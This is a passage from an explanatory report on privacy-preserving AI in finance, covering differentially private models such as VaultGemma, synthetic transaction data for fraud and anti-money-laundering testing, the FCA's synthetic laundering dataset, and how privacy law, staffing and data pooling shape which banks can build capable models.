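| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google put the gap at roughly five years. Some of it may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe rather than from the noise. In return, VaultGemma reproduced none of about a million training passages when Google's researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of each. All the ordinary Gemma models they tested reproduced some.

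VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. Google's training mix could include the same document up to seven times. If a document appears seven times and fills one sequence each time, its guarantee weakens to an ε of 14. To protect each customer, a bank training on emails would have to group them by customer.

Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each statement against the original. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's statements were supported, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. The researchers also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on new articles about AI. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score from 32.9% to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8%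 at an ε of 16. At an ε of 8 the score was 31.6%, so the model had learned nothing measurable. A language model did the checking, and its judgments sometimes differed from people's, but human reviewers also found more unsupported statements after private fine-tuning.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. At an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. A bank would want this result for a customer's phone number, but the model would also fail to learn a clause that appears in only a few contracts, and it might invent one instead. A bank that trains privately should therefore supply such facts through retrieval. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge, so a bank could still use it to teach a model a task or a format.

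### Fitting a generator and drawing records

To make synthetic data, a bank fits a generator to its real records and draws artificial ones from it. One widely used private method, the Adaptive and Iterative Mechanism (AIM), works from counts. Suppose a lender has 8,000 borrowers over 75, of whom 80 defaulted. A simplified version of the method adds noise to the 80 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, enough for an ε of 1, and might record 79 or 82. It does the same for other combinations of columns, fits a probability model to all the noisy counts, and draws rows from that model. Drawing more rows does not reduce privacy further, because the generator does not use the real records again.

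However, all the counts share one privacy budget. If the lender splits an ε of 1 equally among 1,000 tables of counts, the noise in each count grows to about 1,400, far more than the 80 defaults. AIM therefore uses the budget on the combinations that its current model reproduces worst. It works much better on a dozen columns than on a full customer history.

Neural networks are the main alternative. In CTGAN, one network generates rows and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Only the second network uses real records, so only its training needs noise. Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, found that earlier private versions still leaked information outside that training, and built a version to close the gaps. One gap arises because ordinary CTGAN uses the real data to set the ranges into which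 it sorts amounts.

Zuo and colleagues then trained classifiers on synthetic credit records and tested them on real ones. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on each of the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | Records | Trained on real data | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese card customers | 30,000 | 65.8% | 61.3% | 61.4% | 55.4% |
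| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 59.4% | 59.1% | 63.3% | 54.1% |
| German borrowers | 1,000 | 68.6% | 50.5% | 49.4% | 50.1% |

The German dataset was too small for private generation to work at all. On Give Me Some Credit, one synthetic dataset gave better results than the real one, possibly because the generator produced more borrowers in financial distress (10.4% instead of 6.7%). A second private generator, DP-TVAE, produced almost no defaulters. They made up 22.1% of the Taiwanese customers but only 1.35% of its records at an ε of 1, and practically none at 5 or 10. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy could miss this, since a model that never predicts default would be right about 78% of the time.

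In *Evaluating LLM Simulators as Differentially Private Data Generators* (2026), Bouzid, Yuan and colleagues at Capital One got better results on fraud with AIM, using transactions reduced to 12 simple fields. Fraud models trained on AIM's records scored a ROC-AUC of 0.87 at an ε of 1 and 0.89 at 5 and 10. Those trained on transactions that a language model invented from private customer profiles scored only 0.51 to 0.70. The language model made about 80% of customers retired, compared with 50% in the source data, and put most payments between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m.

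These scores should be read with caution because the "real" test data came from a simulation of 2,000 consumers. AIM also treated each transaction as a separate record. The training sample had about 50 transactions per consumer, so an ε of 1 per transaction could mean an ε of about 50 per consumer.

### Fidelity, usefulness and privacy

Britain's FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, have worked together on how to judge synthetic data. The FCA's *Exploring Synthetic Data Validation* lists three tests: privacy, utility and fidelity. Privacy is the hardest to test. Fidelity means that the synthetic records have the same statistical patterns as the real ones. To measure utility, or usefulness, testers typically train a model on the synthetic records and try it on real ones, as Zuo and colleagues did.

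A generator that copied the customer file would score perfectly on fidelity and usefulness. Unless the generator uses differential privacy, nothing limits how much it can copy. The record of the only 97-year-old borrower with a €2 million mortgage could appear in the output with nothing changed but the name.

Many tools check for copying by measuring the distance from each synthetic row to the closest real one. One common score is the median of these distances, which would hardly change if 100 of 10,000 synthetic rows were exact copies of customers' records. Deleting synthetic rows that are too close to real ones doesn't fully solve the problem, because the resulting gaps can show where the real records are.

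In Zuo and colleagues' tests, these distance scores depended far more on the dataset than on the generator, and one of them had no apparent relation to ε. Their membership attack did no better than guessing in almost every case, even against generators without noise. This does not show that the generators were safe, because the attacker's classifier most often gave the same answer regardless of the data.

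### What synthetic fraud loses

A synthetic dataset can also pass the usual tests of fidelity and usefulness while losing the behavioural patterns that reveal fraud. Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, tested four generators, none with differential privacy, on two fraud datasets. One was IEEE-CIS, a widely used set of card transactions from a 2019 competition.

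A fraud model trained on CTGAN's records scored a ROC-AUC of 0.798 on real data, against 0.903 for one trained on real records. With another generator, GaussianCopula, the score was 0.523, barely better than guessing. Sajja then compared synthetic and real data on the timing of payments and how often fraudulent cards triggered common warning rules. A score of 1 would mean that the synthetic data differed from the real data no more than two random halves of the real data differ from each other. The four generators scored between 24 and 39.

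The main reason is that most of these generators create each row separately. Three payments in a minute look suspicious only when seen together, and a fraud ring shows up only because several accounts share a device. Sajja proves that a generator of independent rows cannot reproduce such rings, however much data it trains on. Such data would also be a poor substitute for real records in pre-training a transaction model, which learns from the order and timing of events.

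The error can carry over into a bank's fraud rules. One common rule flags a card after more than three transactions in an hour. The share of fraudulent cards that triggered it was 36 percentage points lower in CTGAN's data than in the real data. A bank that used the synthetic data to set its threshold would get it wrong for real cards.

### The FCA's laundering dataset

The FCA set up a group of 20 experts on synthetic data in March 2023. The group's first report, the FCA's *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024), covered uses such as correcting bias, testing systems and sharing data. Its second report, in August 2025, dealt with governance and offered good practice instead of formal guidance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA report using synthetic data in financial services* (2025).

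*Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that the FCA has since built for testing anti-money-laundering tools. The team started with real banking records that the source had already anonymised. Specialists added known laundering patterns, such as splitting payments to stay below a reporting threshold, and the team then used AIM to generate new records. AIM creates each transaction independently, so it could not reliably reproduce patterns that unfold over time. The team therefore added laundering patterns to some of the synthetic accounts afterwards. It also shortened postcodes to their first half, because a full postcode can help to identify someone.

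The FCA found little statistical difference between the dataset and its source, although some synthetic customers had implausibly many accounts. Standard detection methods found some of the laundering patterns easily and others with difficulty, as the team had intended. But the report doesn't give ε or the detection rates, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the privacy protection is or how hard the patterns were to detect.

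Firms could use the data in an FCA programme from 13 May to 8 July 2026, under contract and strict controls. No results appear to be public. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Plans 2027 Quantum Experiments on Financial Crime* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to offer a synthetic dataset again in 2027 for quantum computing experiments.

### Letting outsiders build and test tools

A small software company normally has no bank records, and a bank has little reason to send any to a company whose product may not work. Synthetic data lets the company build and demonstrate its product first. Gosland and colleagues argue that this will help new firms compete with those that already have privileged access to banks' data.

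Synthetic data can even be better than real data for measuring detection. Suppose 100 customers launder money and the bank has caught 60 of them. A model that finds 54 of those 60 appears to catch 90%, but if it finds none of the other 40, it catches only 54%. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for AMLworld, IBM's widely used set of simulated payments, whose creators know which payments are laundering because they simulated the laundering themselves.

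It is less clear whether models that perform well on artificial payments also perform well on real ones. Jensen and colleagues reported in 2023 that they did for SynthAML, a dataset of more than 16 million artificial transactions modelled on records from the Danish bank Spar Nord. Other researchers still check their models on real data. *TRACK* (2026), for example, tests a laundering detector on AMLworld and then on a private network of real payments between banks.

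Synthetic records are least reliable for detecting crimes nobody has described yet. The FCA's specialists could add only the laundering patterns they knew. Gosland and colleagues warn that firms may tune their tools to these patterns, or to accidental quirks of the generator, without getting better at catching real launderers. They conclude that synthetic data should complement live data, not replace it.

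Simulations have a similar weakness. Ibikunle and colleagues favour simulators that start from differentially private statistics, partly because these can model events missing from past records, such as a bank run. But they caution that small errors can build up as a simulation runs. One mobile-money simulator takes 720 steps, each starting from the balances the previous one produced.

A bank can use synthetic data without relying on it for the final decision. It can give a supplier synthetic records to develop a fraud tool, then run the finished tool on real payments on its own machines and send back only summary scores. The supplier never receives a customer's record, and the bank sets the tool's thresholds using real fraud cases. The bank still needs a legal basis for using customer data to train the generator and run the final test.

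## Which organisations can build capable systems

A software company can develop a fraud tool on synthetic payments, but someone has to supply real fraud cases before a bank can rely on it. Institutions with many customers already have those cases. Small ones have to buy a model that someone else trained or find a way to share data, and the law often restricts sharing data more than it restricts an institution from training on its own.

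### The gap the US Treasury found

The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) drew on 42 interviews in late 2023 to describe a gap between large and small institutions. One large firm estimated that models trained only on its own past data had cut fraud by 50%. One firm had about 400 people working on AI to prevent fraud. Smaller institutions said they had too little data to build fraud models even if they could find the staff and computers. Some had trouble getting their own data from the suppliers that run their account systems.

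Treasury expected criminals blocked by a large bank to move on to smaller ones. Several interviewees thought this could eventually push small institutions to merge. The 50% figure is one firm's own estimate, and nobody has published a count of fraud moving from large banks to small ones.

American financial firms have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks through a shared centre since 1999. In 2024, the Treasury found no equivalent for fraud, though the American Bankers Association was developing an exchange aimed partly at small banks. Two years later, firms at a roundtable were still asking regulators to make it easier to share information on check fraud, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026).

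In June 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced FinCEN's new guidance on sharing data about suspected fraud. Pape reports that this data can include transaction records, device numbers, internet addresses and security video. A bank no longer needs to identify laundered money before it shares data, but it must register with FinCEN. It may use the data it receives only against money laundering and the fraud behind it, so it could not train a credit model on that data. Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator, told Pape that no court had tested whether the legal protection for sharing covers fraud. The guidance also does not create a pool of several years' confirmed cases, which a small bank would need to train a model.

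### How the organisations compare

| Organisation | Records | Legal room to train | Computing | Specialist staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest banks | Accounts, cards and loans of tens of millions of people | Own customers' data, under different rules in each country | Own data centres and clouds | Thousands |
| Large cloud-born fintechs | Full digital histories, but fewer years of loans | Same privacy law as banks | Rented | Enough for their own models |
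| Card networks | Payments from many banks, but not salaries or most loan outcomes | Depends partly on contracts with banks | Large | Many |
| Data vendors and consortia | One kind of record from many institutions | Contracts and permitted uses | Moderate to large | Many |
| Small and mid-sized banks | Few rare cases | Same basic duties as large banks | Mostly a supplier's | Few or none |
| Insurers | Claims, often with medical notes | Tight limits on health data | Varies with size | Varies with size |
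| AI companies | Very few financial records | Business contracts usually bar training on customers' data | Largest | Most |

Revolut and Nubank show that a bank can build a strong transaction model without a long history. Both started in the cloud and record nearly everything a customer does in one system. But both are now large, and a new fintech with 50,000 customers has the same shortage of fraud cases as a local bank of that size.

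Commercial data pools are much older than today's AI models. Since 1992, lenders have sent card transactions to the consortium behind Falcon, a fraud detector now owned by the American company FICO, and later reported which were fraudulent. FICO trains models on the combined records and sells the results back to lenders. A small bank can therefore benefit from thousands of other institutions' fraud cases without seeing their customers' data, but it has to accept FICO's price and choice of model.

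Credit bureaus such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion hold repayment data from many lenders, which no single lender can collect. If one bank refuses a borrower and another lends to them, the bureau may learn whether they repaid. This partly fills a gap in the first bank's records, which don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A bureau usually sees balances and missed payments but not individual purchases, and US law limits the purposes for which it may supply a person's report.

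American insurers pool claims through Verisk, a data company with a database of more than a billion claims. An insurer can use it to check whether someone has claimed for the same injury before. Insurers have been able to pool loss statistics for decades because a 1945 federal law partly exempts insurance from competition law where states regulate it. This long practice of pooling makes a shared pricing model easier to build than one trained on doctors' notes, because using the notes still raises all the problems of health data.

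OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can train far larger models than any bank, but they cannot see who repaid a loan unless someone gives them the records. Banks have little reason to share theirs if the model would also serve their rivals. General language work doesn't require such records, and 63% of the financial firms surveyed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance run internal workflows on outside foundation models. So a large bank will typically rent or download its language model and train its own fraud model.

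### What the largest banks spend

JPMorganChase has a technology budget of about $19.8 billion for 2026. This is nearly a fifth of the bank's projected expenses of $105 billion, reported in Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears*. Most of the technology budget is not for AI. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, put AI spending at about $2 billion a year in October 2025 and has since said that both the investment and the payoff are hard to measure.

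Bank of America spent around $13 billion on technology in 2025 and planned to spend 10% more on technology development in 2026, according to Business Insider's *Bank of America Is Upping Its Tech Budget as Wall Street Goes*. Banks surveyed by KPMG (2026) in early 2026 expected to invest an average of $177 million each in AI over the next 12 months, up from $133 million a quarter earlier.

In the Cambridge survey, 53% of financial firms reported spending less than $100,000 a year on AI. A budget of $100,000 would pay for the chips in PRAGMA's largest training run four times over, at the lowest price given earlier, but one engineer at $15,000 a month would use it up in under seven months. The cost of staff therefore limits a small firm much more than the cost of chips.

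AI specialists are concentrated in a few banks. Evident, a company that ranks large banks on AI, counted nearly 90,000 people in AI-related jobs at the banks it tracked in 2025. Ten banks employed almost half of them. DIGIT reports that the number of people in these jobs grew by 24.8% in a year, while the banks' total staff grew by 5.3%. The count includes data engineers, product managers and people who check models for risk, so the number who could design a transaction model is much smaller.

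Some banks get this capacity by buying other companies. Capital One added more than 2,200 AI staff, largely by acquiring Discover, according to Banking Dive. Discover had millions of card customers and its own payment network, so Capital One also gained records without having to persuade a rival to share them.

Research is even more concentrated. Five banks produced 56% of the 2,872 AI papers that large banks published between 2023 and 2025, according to Evident's *Talent depth and research focus reveal which banks are building scalable AI* (2026).

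Crosman (2026), in *JPMorganChase still tops AI ranking as big-bank lead widens*, reports that the big banks widened their lead in Evident's 2026 AI ranking. JPMorgan, Capital One and Royal Bank of Canada took the top places. Evident scores banks on talent, innovation, leadership and transparency. It does not test their models, so a bank that publishes a lot may rank above one with a better but undisclosed fraud detector.

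### Why compliance weighs more on small firms

Many of the costs of using customer data lawfully do not depend on the number of customers. A bank with 50,000 customers and a bank with 26 million both need a privacy assessment, a supplier contract and tests for leaks and bias.

Suppose this work costs €300,000 for a new fraud model that saves €2.50 per customer each year. The large bank spends about one cent per customer and saves €65 million in the first year. The small bank spends €6 per customer and saves €125,000 a year, so it needs almost two and a half years to recover the cost, and fraudsters may have changed their methods by then. A bank would need 120,000 customers to break even within a year.

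The calculation favours the small bank because it assumes that the model works equally well there, which is unlikely with 50 fraud cases a year. If the bank buys a finished model, the supplier can spread much of the testing over all its customers, but the bank still has to check how well the model works on the bank's own customers.

### How the GDPR changed firms' use of data

The best large-scale evidence on the cost of privacy law comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026). The paper uses seven years of records from a global cloud provider, which show how many gigabytes each customer stored and how many hours of processing it bought. From a sample of 37,304 firms, it compares those that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States, before and after the GDPR took effect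 in May 2018.

Two years later, the European firms were storing about 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. Slower growth can produce such a gap even if no firm deletes any data. If an American firm's storage grew from 100 to 160 units while a European firm's grew from 100 to 120, the European firm would have 25% less than expected.

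The researchers also estimated how much more expensive the law had made data, using changes in firms' balance between storage and computing that cloud prices didn't explain. On average, European firms behaved as if data had become 22% more expensive. The increase was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. These figures cover costs that rise with the amount of data, such as security and handling customers' deletion requests. A one-off cost like the €300,000 above would be extra, and would widen the gap between small and large firms.

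Data and computing were strong complements, so a firm with less data could not easily compensate by using more computing power. Visa's experiments suggest the same is true of transaction models, because enlarging the model brought diminishing gains.

Overall production costs rose by only 0.08% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software, because data storage is a small part of most firms' costs. The increase still totalled €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied.

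These results apply only partly to banks. Of the firms studied, 2,057 were in finance and insurance, but the researchers gave no separate estimate for them. The mixed group of industries that includes finance stored 35% less data and did 16% less computing. The comparison leaves out multinationals, and so most of the banks that could train a large transaction model. The main sample also ends in March 2020. Banks must keep many records by law, which limits how far they can cut storage.

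More importantly, the provider's records measure data storage and processing time, but not what firms used them for. A bank could store as much as before and still stop its data scientists from using the files. The small rise in total costs is also weak evidence about a company whose product is a model of customer behaviour, and it leaves out models that firms decided not to build. The finding that small firms faced a steeper increase is the most useful for banks, because the reasons for it, such as having fewer lawyers and security staff, also apply to banks.

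### California's privacy law and online lenders

A privacy law can also increase the amount of data that companies receive. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, lets residents tell a company to delete their data or stop selling it. In *Privacy regulation and fintech lending*, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023) tested its effect on mortgages. They compared fintech lenders with banks, using applications from 2018 to 2021 in counties on both sides of California's borders with neighbouring states.

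After the law took effect, applications to fintechs rose by about 14% relative to banks, and the fintechs' market share grew by two percentage points. Their interest rates fell by about 0.08 percentage points relative to banks' rates, or roughly $320 in the first year on a $400,000 loan. In areas with many minority residents, they fell by up to 0.12 points. Fintechs also refused more applicants, varied their rates more between borrowers and relied more on unconventional credit scores. The later journal version of *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending* adds that defaults fell more at fintechs than at other lenders.

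Doerr and colleagues conclude that people trusted fintechs less than banks with their data, and that the law reassured them. With more information, the fintechs could judge borrowers better. One objection is that the pandemic drove people to apply online in the same year. But higher demand should have raised fintechs' rates, and the result held when the researchers controlled for how badly Covid-19 hit each area. Another objection is that the law may have raised costs more for banks than for fintechs. The researchers reply that this alone would not explain why fintechs refused more people and tailored prices more to each borrower.

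A harder problem is that the California law exempts information already covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including most of what people put in a mortgage application. Applicants may not have known this and may have felt safer anyway. If so, the result depends more on what people believed about the law than on the rights it gave them over their loan files.

The study also concerns people who shared data to get a loan for themselves, so it doesn't show that they would let a lender train a model on their payments for other purposes. It does weaken the claim that privacy rights always reduce the data available to lenders. A bank that offers a clear way to opt out might lose some records but gain others from customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. An established bank sees its existing customers' payments whether or not they trust it, so this effect would matter more to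 a new lender.

### Whether privacy law is the main obstacle

A rival explanation is that staffing, old systems and poor data hold institutions back more than privacy law does. American banks don't need a separate legal basis to train a model in-house, yet the US Treasury found a wide gap between large and small banks, so privacy law on training cannot have caused most of that gap.

In the Cambridge survey, 47% of fintechs said they had reached an advanced stage of AI adoption, compared with 30% of traditional institutions. Firms in the same country generally face the same privacy law, so fintechs' newer systems and different staff are more likely reasons for the difference. However, the survey did not match firms by country or size, and adopting AI may mean using a chatbot rather than training a model on customer records.

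UBS was the only European bank in the top ten of Evident's 2026 ranking, according to Euronews' *UBS only European bank in AI adoption top 10 led by JPMorgan* (2026). UBS is Swiss, so no bank based in the EU made the top ten. This would be expected if the GDPR slowed banks down, but also if the banks with the largest budgets ranked highest. Revolut built PRAGMA while serving millions of customers under the GDPR or Britain's version of it, so the law does not rule such models out.

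The poor data in the rival explanation is often partly a result of the law. A small bank has too few fraud cases partly because secrecy duties and fear of lawsuits keep it from combining its files with those of other banks. Demirer and colleagues found that the law also made data more expensive, which would leave firms with less of it.

Whether privacy law is the main obstacle depends on the institution. A small bank with 50 fraud cases a year and no engineers would still lack the data and staff even if it could ignore privacy law for its own customers. For an insurer with a million injury claims and a good data team, restrictions on health data may be the main obstacle. A large bank with customers in India, China and Germany has the staff and the records, but rules on where data is kept prevent it from combining those records.

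### Open banking as a source of records

Open banking lets customers tell their bank to share account data with another company. A newcomer can then see years of a person's behaviour that the established bank would otherwise keep to itself.

Trustly, which lets shoppers pay straight from their bank accounts, trained a model on such data from 10 million accounts at about 10,000 institutions in the United States and Canada (Polleti, Santana and Fontes, 2025, *Open Banking Foundational Model*). The company wrote each transaction as a short sentence giving the direction, amount and bank's description, and trained the model to fill in hidden words, much as Revolut did with its events.

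The researchers tested the model on 19 tasks against conventional features and another kind of sequence model. Two versions of the Trustly model usually did best, particularly at predicting the type of account and where its owner lived. On the risk tasks, one version was best at predicting payments that would fail for lack of funds, but the conventional features were best at predicting unauthorised payments and stop orders. Trustly published only relative scores, in which the best method on each task gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so the scores don't show how large the differences were.

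Trustly's data was broad but had less depth than a bank's own files. It covered at most 90 days of history per account, and the training data totalled 492 million tokens, about one four-hundredth of Revolut's. The model could usually process fewer than 20 transactions at a time. Trustly also sees whether a payment fails, but generally not whether someone repays a mortgage. Open banking therefore looks more useful for judging a new customer quickly than for replacing a large bank's credit history.

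The customer's permission may not extend to training. EU payment law bars a company that collects account information from using it for anything except the service the customer asked for. Someone who connects an account to pay for shoes has not clearly agreed to let their data train a credit model. The Trustly model could also predict people's age and gender after the company had removed identifying details, which customers might not expect from a payment service.

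Established banks have some control over the supply of account data. In 2025 JPMorgan began charging the companies that collect this data for access, which costs a start-up relatively more than a large rival. Doerr and colleagues cite research in which open banking encouraged investment in new firms but gave established ones less reason to gather data, since others would share the benefit. They also cite a theoretical argument that a fintech with much better models could use the data to gain more market power than the banks it displaced.

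### Shared models and public computing

A national body can also build one model for many institutions. The innovation arm of India's central bank developed MuleHunter.AI, announced in December 2024, which banks use to find accounts through which criminals move stolen money. Japan's bankers' association set up a company in 2023 to help its members combat money laundering, including through a shared AI system that scores alerts. Both tools are narrow, and banks have a common interest in catching criminals, whereas they compete over whom to lend to.

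A committee of the Reserve Bank of India recommended shared data infrastructure and models designed for Indian finance in August 2025. South Korea's financial regulator announced a platform in December 2024 to help firms choose and test open-weight models, along with a collection of Korean financial text. The platform would spare a small insurer much of the work of comparing models, but a model cannot learn from public financial text which of the insurer's own claims are fraudulent.

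Public computing programmes lower the cost of computing, which is the cheapest part of building a system. The Indian government offers AI developers chips at an average of about ₹65 an hour. At that price, and on equally fast chips, PRAGMA's largest run would cost roughly ₹700,000 (about $8,000), compared with $25,000 at the lowest commercial price used earlier. The $17,000 saved is about one month's pay for an engineer. Japan has also subsidised computing for model developers since 2024. Such subsidies matter more to a company building a large language model, whose computing bill can run to many millions.

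The UK government focused on access and trust in its July 2026 adoption plan. Firms had told it that small companies and newcomers found it harder to get into the regulators' testing programmes, and the government asked regulators to widen access. It also proposed that the industry set up a voluntary scheme in which an independent assessor checks an AI supplier once, against agreed standards, and many firms rely on the result.

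If 500 small firms each spend £20,000 checking the same supplier, they spend £10 million in total. If a shared assessment cost £500,000 and each firm spent £5,000 on its own remaining checks, the total would be £3 million. Each firm would still be responsible for how it used the model. The scheme would cut one of the fixed costs that weigh most on small firms, but it would not give them any more records, and the plan contains no national pool of fraud data.

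### Relying on a few suppliers

Most of these remedies leave small institutions dependent on someone else's model. The three largest providers of core account systems served more than 70% of American banks in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. In the Cambridge survey, the top three cloud providers served more than 80% of financial firms worldwide.

Such concentration can turn one supplier's mistake into a problem for the whole system. If a thousand banks use the same fraud model, a criminal who learns how to get past it can steal from customers at all of them. If many lenders use the same credit model and it overreacts to a fall in house prices, they may all stop lending to the same people at the same time. An outage at a shared supplier could also stop payments at many banks. The UK government wants regulators to assess whether AI and cloud providers should come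 under direct supervision, and it says British banks have "no viable option" but to rely on a few global companies.

Small firms have a strong argument for relying on a shared supplier, since they may otherwise have no good model at all. Suppose a core supplier serves 1,000 banks with 50 fraud cases each a year. If its contracts and the law let it train on all of these cases, it has 50,000 a year, almost twice as many as a single bank with 26 million customers. It can also pay for engineers and round-the-clock security that none of its customers could afford alone. If a regulator pushed these banks to build their own systems, their models would be more varied but mostly worse.

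In the Cambridge survey, 43% of regulators named concentration as a concern, compared with 28% of financial firms. A bank has less reason than a regulator to worry because it benefits directly from a shared model, while much of the damage from a common failure would fall on other banks and their customers.

The risk also varies with the kind of model. A bank can fairly easily replace a language model that summarises documents, because several companies sell similar ones. A fraud model trained on a supplier's pooled data is much harder to replace, because a new supplier would need a comparable pool. The bank can prepare for an outage by keeping its old fraud rules running in the background. It should also negotiate the right to take its own transactions and fraud labels with it if it leaves, because it would need them to train its own model or join another pool.
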